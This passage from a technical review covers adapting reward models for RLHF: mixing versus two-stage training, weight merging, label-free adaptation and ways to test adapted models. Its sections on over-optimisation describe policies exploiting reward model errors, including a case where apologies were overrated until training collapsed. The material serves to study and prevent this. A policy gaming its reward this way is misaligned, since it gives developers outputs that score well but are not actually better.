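Companies have used both mixtures and two-stage training. Meta trained the reward models behind Llama 2 (2023) on mixtures. It had more than a million comparisons of its own, so it didn't need to repeat a small target set hundreds of times. It trained separate models for helpfulness and safety because the two can conflict. The safety model's mixture was about 90% safety pairs and 10% helpfulness pairs, and Meta found the helpfulness pairs especially useful when both answers were safe. Cohere used two stages for the reward model in *Command A* (2025), training first on about 4 million lower-quality pairs and then on about 350,000 better ones.

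The most direct test of the two methods comes from satellite and aerial images. Muhtar, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Driven Curation of Remote Sensing Vision-Language Data via Learned Scoring Models*, built a reward model that scores descriptions of such images and answers to questions about them. They started from a vision-language model, which reads both images and text, and trained it in three stages:

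1. Train only the new reward head on the text preferences in UltraFeedback.
2. Train the head and the image encoder on 72,000 pairs of image captions.
3. Train all the weights on about 59,000 pairs of answers about images, plus a public set of image preferences.

The staged model reached an average accuracy of 92.97%, more than 10% above joint training. The order of the data may not explain the whole gap, because the staged version also trained the head first. A joint run that began with a few hundred steps of head-only training might have closed much of the gap.

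Other experiments compare joint training with target-only training, and their results differ on whether mixing helps. *DMoERM* (2024) trained reward models on roleplay, chitchat and text creation, separately and in every combination. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training pairs | Roleplay | Chitchat | Text creation |
|---|---|---|---|
| That category only | 56.7 | 54.3 | 58.1 |
| All three categories | 52.0 | 51.5 | 54.8 |

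Adding pairs from other categories lowered accuracy in every case. But even the best of these models did not do much better than guessing, so it's hard to know whether the same would happen with models that had learned their task well.

Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, got the opposite result with questions and answers from three Reddit communities, translated into Korean, Thai and Chinese. Training on the translated pairs alone gave an average accuracy of 65.9%. Adding the English pairs raised the average to 67.9%, and accuracy did not fall in any of the nine combinations of community and language. A legal question calls for much the same judgement in English and Korean, while a good roleplay answer may have little in common with good copywriting. Mixing seems to help when the same qualities are preferred in both sets, which is also when preference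 pre-training helps.

Su, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *RM-OPD*, looked more closely at conflicts within a mixture. They used reinforcement learning that rewards correct verdicts to train generative judges, which write a critique and then a verdict. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench as they added domains to the mixture.

| Training | Safety | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9 | 86.6 | 86.8 |
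| Mathematics | 68.9 | 96.4 | 91.6 |
| Mathematics and code | 68.0 | 94.0 | 93.4 |
| All three, mixed | 82.2 | 92.6 | 93.8 |
| All three, distilled from specialists | 84.1 | 95.8 | 95.0 |

In the mixed runs, accuracy in mathematics fell by almost four points as code and safety data were added. The method in the last row avoids most of that loss. Su and colleagues first trained one specialist judge per domain. A new student model then wrote its own critiques, and the specialist for the relevant domain supplied a training signal for every token, based on how likely the specialist would have been to write it. The student kept nearly all of the specialist's accuracy in mathematics. However, this method took four training runs where the mixture took one, and the paper doesn't compare the two at equal computation.

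In the same experiments, equal numbers of examples didn't give the domains equal influence. Critiques of mathematics were so long that they made up 63% of the generated tokens, compared with 22% for code and 15% for safety. Correcting for this imbalance during distillation raised average accuracy by 3.4 points on code and 2.5 points on safety and left mathematics almost unchanged. Scalar reward models don't have this particular problem, because the Bradley–Terry loss counts each pair once, regardless of length.

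*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) provides some related evidence from policies trained on both mathematics and open-ended chat. When the policies were trained on one and then the other, the result depended on which came first. Joint training kept the gains in mathematics and most of those in chat. Policies learn from their own answers, so these results may not carry over to reward models.

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of joint and two-stage training that uses the same broad and target pairs, the same base model, equal computation and equally careful tuning. Until someone does, the case for two-stage training rests mainly on cost and convenience. A team with both data sets could run a small version, with perhaps 100,000 broad pairs and three or four mixture ratios. The joint run should start with a trained head, and the team should score both models on held-out target and broad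 pairs.

### Merging weights instead of mixing data

Teams can also combine models after training. The simplest method takes a weighted average of the weights of a general reward model and a fully refitted copy of it. In the one-weight model, this also reaches the same points, since λ is the share given to the general model. A developer can try ten values of λ without further training. In a real network, averaging two good models does not guarantee a good one, so each value needs to be tested on held-out pairs.

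Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *DogeRM*, merged a general reward model with something easier to find than a second reward model, namely a language model that somebody had already trained on the target subject. Both have to descend from the same original network. The merged model keeps the reward head, and for the layers below it uses

merged weight = α × domain language model + (1 − α) × reward model

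They set α to 0.35 and recommend values between 0.2 and 0.5. The table shows results for a reward model built on LLaMA-2-7B and two language models trained on mathematics. The last column is the percentage of school maths problems (GSM8K) that a policy solved when the reward model chose among 16 answers.

| Reward model | Mathematics | Code | Hard chat | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 68.2 | 78.9 | 47.6 | 35.3 |
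| Trained further on a small maths set | 68.7 | 79.1 | 48.5 | 35.2 |
| Merged with MetaMath | 79.6 | 85.7 | 44.5 | 40.7 |
| Merged with MAmmoTH | 85.2 | 84.1 | 44.7 | 40.5 |

Gains of 11 and 17 points in mathematics are remarkable for a method that needs no training and uses target pairs only to choose α. The second row, where adaptation does badly, isn't a fair test of it. The reported accuracies suggest that the small maths set held only a few dozen pairs, and adapting a model with 7 billion parameters to so few pairs could hardly have changed it much. Merging also lowered the score on hard chat questions by about three points. Merging with a model trained on code did not improve best-of-16 results on a programming benchmark, where the policy rarely wrote a correct program for the reward model to choose.

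Merging a general reward model with a language model trained on the target domain gives it knowledge of that domain. For example, a language model trained on mathematics has learned how proofs and calculations work, and the reward model can use that knowledge to spot a wrong step. But the language model has not learned which of two correct answers a teacher would prefer. Merging therefore suits a reward model whose errors come from missing knowledge, and would do little for one that wrongly ranks guesses above refusals.

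Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging*, merged a text reward model with a vision-language model built on the same language model, so that the reward model could use images. They kept the vision-language model's image encoder and the reward model's reward head. On VL-RewardBench, a test of answers about images, the vision-language model scored 42.9% as a judge and the text reward model scored 38.9%. Simply averaging their weights gave 51.0%, about the level of random guessing.

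More elaborate merging did better. It computes task vectors, the differences between each model's weights and those of the original network, and adds both to the original. Combined with DARE, which drops part of each difference and rescales the rest, this reached 59.7%. Without the images, the same model fell to 44.5%, so it was using them. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) describes another such procedure, TIES, which prunes the differences and keeps only changes that agree in sign. Li and colleagues found TIES better than DARE when choosing among eight answers about text in images, but worse on VL-RewardBench. No single method is best, so a team needs some labelled pairs to choose one (Li and colleagues used 400).

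Neither team trained a policy with its merged models. A merged reward model could have unusual flaws that show up during reinforcement learning but not on a benchmark, so best-of-n is the safer first use.

### Target answers without labels

Sometimes a team has plenty of prompts and answers from the target domain but nobody to compare them. Wu and Choudhury designed DIAL for this case. It trains on labelled pairs from a source domain and unlabelled answers from the target domain. The language model gets two heads, and each round of training has three parts:

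1. A critic head learns to give source texts higher values than target texts.
2. The language model changes its hidden states to make the critic's average values for the two domains as similar as possible.
3. The reward head and the language model learn from the source pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss.

If it works, the hidden states no longer show which domain a text comes from, but still separate good answers from bad ones. The reward head then has little choice but to treat both domains alike. The reason to expect lower target error is an inequality:

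target error ≤ source error + (K/2) × distance between the domains

K limits how fast the reward can change as its input changes, and the distance is Wasserstein, the least total movement that would turn one distribution into the other. DIAL is designed to reduce both terms on the right-hand side of the inequality. The inequality assumes that the same underlying reward applies in both domains. If lawyers and chatbot users want different things, the bound no longer holds, and aligning the domains may hide the features that distinguish one domain from the other.

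Wu and Choudhury tested DIAL on a 2-billion-parameter model. The first three rows give accuracy in percent and the last gives the correlation with human essay marks.

| Source → target | Source labels only | DIAL | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English → three other languages | 62.0 | 66.1 | 65.9 |
| Tidy text → real Reddit posts | 67.0 | 70.3 | 72.7 |
| 10 labelled safety pairs → full set | 84.3 | 92.0 | 100 |
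| Short arguments → long essays | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.86 |

For translation, unlabelled text did as well as labels, but this is a nearly ideal case because the preferences barely change. For essays, DIAL closed less than a fifth of the gap, and adding a text loss to training on the short arguments did about as well. Judging a thesis statement is apparently too different from judging an essay for any alignment of hidden states to close the gap. With only 10 labelled pairs, the result also depended on which 10 were used, ranging from 85% to 97%.

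Aligning the source and target domains can match the wrong examples. Wu and Choudhury illustrate this with the task of picking the odd one out. Suppose the source task hides a vegetable among fruit and the target task hides a fruit among vegetables. The model can correctly match source fruit with target vegetables, or it can match fruit with fruit and learn "not fruit", which gives the wrong answer in the target task. A team can tell which happened only by testing on labelled target pairs, so it needs a few hundred of them even if it trains without target labels.

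He, Wang and colleagues (2024) used a simpler method, self-training, in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*. They trained a model on a small labelled set, used it to label the remaining pairs, kept the labels to which it assigned at least 80% probability, and trained again on the enlarged set. Their model reads both answers at once, but the method would also work with an ordinary reward model. Starting with a sixteenth of the labels, an 8-billion-parameter model improved from 68.8% to 84.2% on RewardBench in three rounds, compared with 86.2% when trained on all the labels.

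Here the labelled and unlabelled pairs came from the same collection, so the model was labelling the kind of pair it had been trained on. Adaptation to a new domain is harder. A general reward model that ranks guesses above refusals will mislabel most pairs that contrast the two, often with high confidence, and training on those labels will make it more confident in its mistakes. In He and colleagues' experiments, PairRM shows a milder form of this problem. It was already a finished reward model and was given no new labels. Self-training raised its average accuracy from 58.0% to 70.1%, mostly through gains on safety, but lowered its accuracy on hard chat questions from 53.3% to 43.0%.

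A larger teacher model can supply the labels instead. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, did this for policies moving from summarising Reddit posts to summarising news. In each pair, they labelled the teacher's summary as preferred and the human reference as rejected. An 8-billion-parameter policy trained to imitate the teacher's summaries beat the human reference in 83% of comparisons, against 55% for one trained to imitate the human summaries. On cooking questions, the same change made no real difference to the other policy they tested (66.7% either way).

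The gain on news came with mode collapse, in which the policy's answers to a prompt became very similar. A reward model can't collapse like this because it doesn't write answers, but if the teacher's answer is always the preferred one, the model can fit every pair by recognising the teacher's style. It would be better to have the teacher compare two answers from the same policy. The win rates may also be too high, because the judge was another language model and may have favoured the teacher's style.

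Machine labels probably do the least harm when a model trains on them before human labels. *CMI-RewardBench* (2026) describes a reward model for music that trained on machine-labelled pairs for 2,000 steps and then on 6,647 human-labelled examples. Its developers softened the labels in the first stage to keep the model from becoming overconfident in mistakes that the second stage would have to correct. Some of the human labels were ratings from 1 to 5, and the model learned the multiplier and offset for that scale during training.

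### Putting the preferences in the prompt

A reward model might not need new weights if it could infer a person's preferences from a few of their choices given as input. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) studies this idea mathematically and finds an obstacle. It assumes that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the answer and that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. A transformer with a single layer of linear attention, a simplified version of the attention used in language models, takes a person's choices as input and predicts the next one.

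Such a layer can only average the choices and apply a fixed linear map to the result, but the average levels off as preferences get stronger. For example, suppose the answers in each pair differ by one unit on one feature, and a choice counts as +1 if the person picks the answer with more of that feature and −1 otherwise. If the person's weight on the feature is 1, the average choice is 0.46. If the weight is 4, the average is 0.96, only about twice as large. A linear map that recovers the weight of 1 correctly will therefore give an estimate of 2.1 for the weight of 4.

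This can reverse a ranking. Suppose a person gives accuracy a weight of 4 and brevity a weight of 1, and compares an answer that is one unit more accurate with one that is three units briefer. The accurate answer should win 4 to 3, but with the recovered weights it loses 2.1 to 3. More examples don't help, because the average is already exact. Sun and colleagues prove that for some people the predicted probabilities stay wrong even with unlimited examples and perfect training.

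They conclude that binary choices can't support this kind of adaptation even in expressive transformers, but this goes further than their theorem. Under the same assumptions, fitting a Bradley–Terry model to enough binary choices recovers the person's weights, as long as the pairs vary on every feature. The choices therefore contain enough information, and the failure comes from the single linear layer. A deeper network might learn to undo the flattening, but experiments would have to test whether large language models do so.

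Sun and colleagues' remedy is to record how long each choice took. People tend to decide quickly when they have a strong preference and slowly when they hardly care, so response time carries the information about strength that the average choice loses. They show that, with response times, the same kind of model can recover the weights of a person it was not trained on. The idea is easy to try, since labelling software can record times automatically. For long answers, though, much of the time is spent reading, and an annotator who takes a break will wrongly appear undecided.

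### Which method fits which team

Access to data often determines which method a team can use. A team that has a downloaded reward model but not the data it was trained on can adapt or merge the model, but can't train jointly. Joint training makes most sense for a team that has both the broad and target datasets, with hundreds of thousands of target pairs, and wants one model to serve all its users.

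The compute needed depends on the number of domains. Five separate joint models, each trained on 15 million broad pairs and 7,000 target pairs, would process about 75 million pairs in total, while one general model adapted five times would process little more than 15 million. A single joint model for all five domains would take about as much compute as the general model, but its domains may conflict, as mathematics and safety did for Su and colleagues. Adding a sixth domain later would require another full joint training run, whereas adapting the general model would take minutes or hours.

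If a team has no target labels beyond a test set, merging is the obvious method to try, provided a language model for the subject exists on the same base. DIAL is worth its extra complexity mainly when the preferences stay the same and only the surface form of the text changes, as with a new language. Self-training needs a model that is already mostly right about the target domain. Once a team has a few thousand reliable target pairs, ordinary adaptation is easier than any of these methods and can correct preferences that the general model has reversed.

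## Testing the adapted model in use

Developers usually start by measuring an adapted reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs from the target domain. This accuracy is an average over all the pairs, but best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning favor the answers with the highest scores, and some answers score highly only because the model overrates them.

Suppose the true quality of the answers to a prompt has a standard deviation of 1. The reward model's score is the true quality plus an independent error with the same standard deviation, and both quality and error are normally distributed. This model ranks 75% of random pairs correctly. When it picks the best of 16 answers, the winner's score is on average 2.5 points above the mean, of which 1.25 points are true quality and 1.25 are error. A perfect model's pick would average 1.77 points above the mean in true quality.

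Errors of this kind make selection less useful but not harmful. Rare, large errors are more dangerous. Suppose 1% of the policy's answers contain a needless apology and the reward model scores all of those answers far too high. Only about 2% of random pairs contain exactly one answer with an apology, so the error lowers accuracy by at most two percentage points. But in best-of-64 sampling, there is a 47% chance that at least one answer contains an apology, in which case the reward model selects an answer with one.

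*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a real case. A reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies, and the policy produced more and more of them until training collapsed. The usual KL penalty limits this without preventing it. The policy that maximises the total reward has a simple form:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(score / λ)

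If apologies make up 1% of answers and score 2 points higher than all other answers, a λ of 0.5 raises their share to 36%, and a λ of 0.25 raises it to 97%. *CriticHack* (2026) uses this formula to predict which outcomes training will amplify in robot policies. A developer can do the same before training by sampling a few thousand answers from the starting policy, weighting each by exp(score / λ), and reading those with the largest weights. This only finds faults that the starting policy already triggers occasionally.

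### Four tests, cheapest first

1. Score the adapted model, the general model, a target-only model and a prompted judge on the same held-out target pairs.
2. Repeat the comparison on target pairs that differ in a known way from the training pairs.
3. Let each model choose among the same answers from the policy, and have independent judges compare the choices.
4. Train the policy briefly with the adapted model and with its strongest rival, and have independent judges compare the two policies.

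The first step should include tests on broad preference pairs to check whether the adapted model has forgotten what it learned in pre-training. If it does clearly worse than the general model on those pairs, there is no need to train a policy with it.

The first test needs enough pairs to tell the models apart. The standard error of an accuracy is

standard error = √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / number of pairs)

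If a reward model scores 75% accuracy, the standard error of that score is 2.2 percentage points with 400 test pairs and 1.2 points with 1,331, the size of the Chinese LegalRewardBench. If a team tested two such models on separate sets of 400 pairs, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of 3.1 points.

Testing both models on the same 400 pairs measures the difference between them more precisely than using separate sets, because pairs that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference. Suppose the adapted model alone is right on 40 pairs and the general model alone on 20, so the adapted model leads by 20 pairs, or 5 points. The standard error is roughly the square root of the number of disagreements, √60 ≈ 7.7 pairs, or 1.9 points. The lead is 2.6 standard errors, compared with 1.6 if the team had used separate sets. If several pairs share a prompt,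 they are not independent, and the team should estimate the error by resampling whole prompts.

### Target pairs from somewhere else

Held-out target pairs normally come from the same annotators, period and answer-writing models as the training pairs. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy can drop when these change. They used three data sets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. For each set, they trained a small teacher model on half the training pairs, had it label the other half, and trained an 8-billion-parameter student only on those labels. They then tested the student on held-out pairs from the same set and, with no further training, on the other two sets in its category.

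The table shows accuracy in percent for Llama models. All but the last row trained on HelpSteer3.

| Training of the 8B model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's labels | 75.7 | 54.4 | 68.7 |
| Same, with a penalty on changes to the weights | 76.7 | 57.1 | 72.9 |
| Same, with a penalty on changes to the hidden states | 77.6 | 61.2 | 71.8 |
| True labels | 79.3 | 61.0 | 73.5 |
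| True labels from the set in the column heading | 79.3 | 72.6 | 77.3 |

The student in the first row beats its teacher on HelpSteer3 but does little better than guessing on Anthropic Helpful, another dataset about helpfulness. The teacher's mistakes are only part of the reason, since the model trained on true labels also falls, to 61%. Across all the datasets and both model families, ordinary students trailed models trained on true labels from the dataset being tested by 1.0 point on their own dataset and 6.4 points on the others. When the students were also trained on true labels, the gap on the other datasets was still 5.2 points.

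The data sets differ in many ways, including annotators, instructions and answer length, so the results don't show which difference lowers scores. Preferred answers, for example, average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. Changing the data set doesn't always lower the score. The Llama student trained on RAIL, a harmlessness set, scored 95.7% on PKU-SafeRLHF, while the student trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself scored 90.8%.

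The two penalties are relevant to reducing forgetting because both kept the student close to the original language model and improved its accuracy on the other sets. But the penalty on hidden states was not reliable. A Qwen student trained with it on HelpSteer3 scored 56.8% on Anthropic Helpful, below its teacher's 59.4%. For two-stage training, the natural version would keep the model close to the general reward model instead, but Le and colleagues did not try this.

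Their models all started from language models, so a general reward model might lose less after adaptation. A developer can check this by setting aside a few hundred pairs that differ from the training pairs in one respect at a time. For a support chat, these might be questions about a product launched after the training pairs were collected, pairs from a new group of annotators, or answers from a newer policy. If the adapted model leads the general one by eight points on ordinary held-out pairs but trails it on these, it has mostly learned patterns specific to one data set, and an earlier checkpoint may do better.

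Accuracy also varies between training runs, with a standard deviation of up to 0.8 points in the same study. Two models, each trained once, can therefore differ by a point by chance, even on a very large test set.

### Letting the models choose

Best-of-n tests whether a reward model can find the best answer in a group, which is harder than ranking a pair. Le and colleagues gave their Llama students the four answers to each UltraFeedback prompt. The student trained on UltraFeedback ranked 76.4% of pairs correctly and found the best of four answers 53.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The student trained on HelpSteer3 ranked 69.6% of pairs correctly and found the best answer 45.2% of the time.

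Huang and colleagues checked whether accuracy on LegalRewardBench predicts this kind of performance. A small policy, Qwen3-4B, wrote four answers to each of 100 questions, 50 from each of two Chinese legal benchmarks. Ten judges then each picked one answer per question. Ranking the judges by accuracy on LegalRewardBench gave almost the same order as ranking them by the quality of their picks (Spearman rank correlation of 0.976).

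| Judge | Accuracy on legal pairs | Score of its picks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.0 | 54.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3-8B) | 78.1 | 52.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama-3.1-8B) | 70.9 | 51.3 |
| No selection | – | 51.0 |
| Skywork-Reward (Llama-3.1-8B) | 67.0 | 50.9 |

The strong correlation is encouraging for anyone who can only afford to collect test pairs, but the ten judges' accuracies range from 67% to 85%. A correlation over such a wide range is weak evidence about how two versions of one model, two points apart in accuracy, would compare. Six of the ten judges were also prompted general models, and choosing among four answers does little to expose a judge's weaknesses. Selecting with the best judge gained only 3.3 points, and selecting with the weakest did slightly worse than no selection.

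A reward model's accuracy can also improve while the responses it selects get worse. When Wang and colleagues adapted their 7-billion-parameter model to the RLHFlow pairs, preference pre-training raised its agreement with Chatbot Arena users from 66.2% to 66.8% but lowered the Alpaca Eval score of the responses it picked from sets of 64.

To run its own test, a team can generate 64 answers to each of a few hundred target prompts once and have every reward model choose from the same answers. Random subsets of the 64 give the results for best-of-4 and best-of-16 without further generation. Judges only need to compare answers on prompts where two models chose differently, and they shouldn't see which model chose which answer. The trend across values of n, the number of answers available to choose from, matters more than any single result. If the reward model's scores keep rising with n while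 the judges' ratings level off or fall, the model has started to select answers that it scores too high.

### Over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gave the first detailed measurements of this effect. People's judgements would have been too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters took their place. It labelled pairs of answers, smaller reward models learned from those labels, and the team then optimised answers against the smaller models. The large model's score, which stood for true quality, first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the curves were

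best-of-n: true gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: true gain = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α describes how useful the reward model is at first, and β describes how quickly its errors outweigh that usefulness. Both depend on the reward model. The team fitted the first formula to data up to best-of-1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to best-of-60,000.

For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 0.64 for 4 answers and 3.2 for 64. The true gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that d, which is four times the divergence. If the gain peaks at best-of-64, a developer would have to sample about 900,000 answers per prompt before it fell back to zero. Ordinary best-of-n therefore tends to waste computation before it does serious harm. Reinforcement learning can move the policy much further. It also needs more divergence for the same gain,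 so a KL limit that is safe for one method can't be assumed safe for the other.

Larger reward models and more preference pairs both raised the true score and reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 pairs, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training on the same pairs four times made no difference, but using four times as many pairs helped a great deal. These reward models started from language models, whereas a general reward model already ranks many target pairs correctly before adaptation, so the 2,000-pair threshold may not apply to it.

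Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the number of pairs limits the gain. They found that

true gain ≈ constant × √(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of pairs that trained the reward model and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. They proved that the gain can't grow faster than this in a simplified setting with normally distributed quality. The formula also fitted experiments with up to 300,000 pairs closely, explaining 97% to 99% of the variation.

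Going from 5,000 pairs to 50,000 raises log M from 8.5 to 10.8, so the allowed divergence can grow by about 27% and the largest achievable gain by about 13%. Beyond the allowed divergence, the policy can only move towards answers the pairs give no information about. It is unclear what to count as M for a two-stage model, because the broad pairs also carry some information about the target domain. The formula is still a good reason not to keep an old KL limit after switching to a reward model trained on far fewer pairs.

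### A short policy run

In the last test, the team trains two copies of the policy with the same prompts and settings, one with the adapted reward model and one with the strongest alternative, which will often be the general model. The team should first rescale the two models' scores to a similar spread, so that the KL penalty is equally strong for both. It saves checkpoints during training and has judges compare each checkpoint's responses with those of the starting policy. With 400 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 2.5 points, so 55% is just enough to suggest an improvement.

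The judges have to be independent of the reward model. A language model that labelled the target pairs is a poor choice, because it will repeat the mistakes that the reward model learned from it. Bai and colleagues used a check that needs no new labels. They split their preference pairs in half, trained a reward model on each half, then trained the policy with one and scored it with the other. The two models' scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training gave higher average scores, so the policy had begun to exploit errors specific to that model.

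A small target set may not have enough data to split between two reward models. Two models trained from the same base model on the same annotators' preferences will also share many errors, such as a bias toward long answers, and checking one against the other can't detect those. People should therefore compare at least some of the final answers.

In the most relevant policy run, Wang and colleagues trained two 72-billion-parameter reward models on the same in-house preference pairs, after first pre-training one of them on preferences from forum votes. They then used each reward model to train a 32-billion-parameter policy, QwQ-32B.

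| Benchmark | Target-only reward model | Two-stage reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (in-house) | 60.06 | 62.37 |
| Code (in-house) | 56.63 | 64.51 |
| Open questions (in-house) | 70.32 | 71.42 |
| Creative writing (in-house) | 73.52 | 78.07 |
| Following instructions (in-house) | 61.19 | 66.22 |
| Arena Hard | 91.06 | 93.13 |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 8.56 | 8.62 |
| Alpaca Eval | 90.90 | 91.04 |

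The two-stage reward model produced the better policy on all eight benchmarks, with a gain of almost 8 points on code but only 0.14 on Alpaca Eval, where there was little room to improve. Creative writing improved by 4.6 points, even though preference pre-training had raised the 72-billion-parameter models' accuracy on subjective pairs by only about a point. A team that measured only held-out accuracy might have decided that the first stage wasn't worthwhile for writing.

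The results come from one run per reward model, without error bars. The table compares two-stage training with target-only training, which shows what the first stage added. Measuring the effect of adaptation would require training a policy with the unadapted general model, which nobody did.

### When to collect fresh pairs

As the policy changes, it stops writing the kind of answers the reward model was trained on. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that even unlimited preference pairs from the starting policy may not solve this. A reward model can't match people's preferences perfectly everywhere, so training makes it most accurate on the answers it sees most often, which come from the starting policy. Different parameters would usually fit the current policy's answers better.

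The remedy is to pause the policy's training, retrain the reward model with more weight on old pairs whose answers the current policy is more likely to write, and then continue. The KL penalty is also changed to measure distance from the current policy instead of the original one. On a summarising task with a 1-billion-parameter policy, retraining twice raised the share of summaries that beat the reference from 62.9% to 73.6%. When GPT-4.1 nano labelled the pairs and judged the summaries, the share rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

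Much of this may come from the change to the penalty. In a separate single run, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. The raw weights vary so much that the team had to flatten them severely. Most of the experiments raised them to the power of 0.001, which turns a ratio of a million into 1.014. The method also requires the probability that the starting policy gave each answer. A team can compute this for target pairs that its own policy wrote, but not for most downloaded pairs.

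Collecting fresh pairs from the current policy is the more direct solution, and a falling win rate with rising scores is a good reason to do so, first as a test. If the reward model ranks 76% of the old held-out pairs correctly but only 66% of 400 fresh ones, the drop is too large to be chance. But a trained policy's answers are often more alike, which makes them harder for anyone to rank. The team should run a prompted judge on both sets and check how often annotators agree on each. If the judge's accuracy and annotator agreement fall just as far, the fresh pairs are harder. If only the reward model gets worse, the policy has moved beyond what the reward model learned, and another round of adaptation is worthwhile.

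*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* reports on four such rounds, using a large reward model in place of annotators. Each round collected preferences on 1,000 prompts from the latest policy. Over-optimisation decreased each round but did not disappear, and the gains levelled off after the third. Training the reward model on the pairs from all rounds worked better than using only the newest pairs or a fixed-size sample. Each round also started reward model training from the same initial checkpoint. In two-stage training, the equivalent is returning to the saved general model and adapting it to all the target-domain pairs collected so far, which also prevents forgetting from accumulating over the rounds.

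The policy should also restart from its original version in every round, since policies trained this way did best. When training continued from the latest policy instead, a policy that had learned to exploit its reward model rarely recovered, even with a better reward model. The experiments used a policy with 410 million parameters and reward models with at most 160 million, so the number of useful rounds may differ for larger models. Bai and colleagues updated much larger models about once a week, and crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistants. The fresh pairs also added high-quality answers, which the earlier data had largely lacked.

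A team that uses its reward model only for best-of-n has less need for further rounds. The policy's answers don't drift, so the team needs fresh pairs mainly when it replaces the policy or users start asking for different things.
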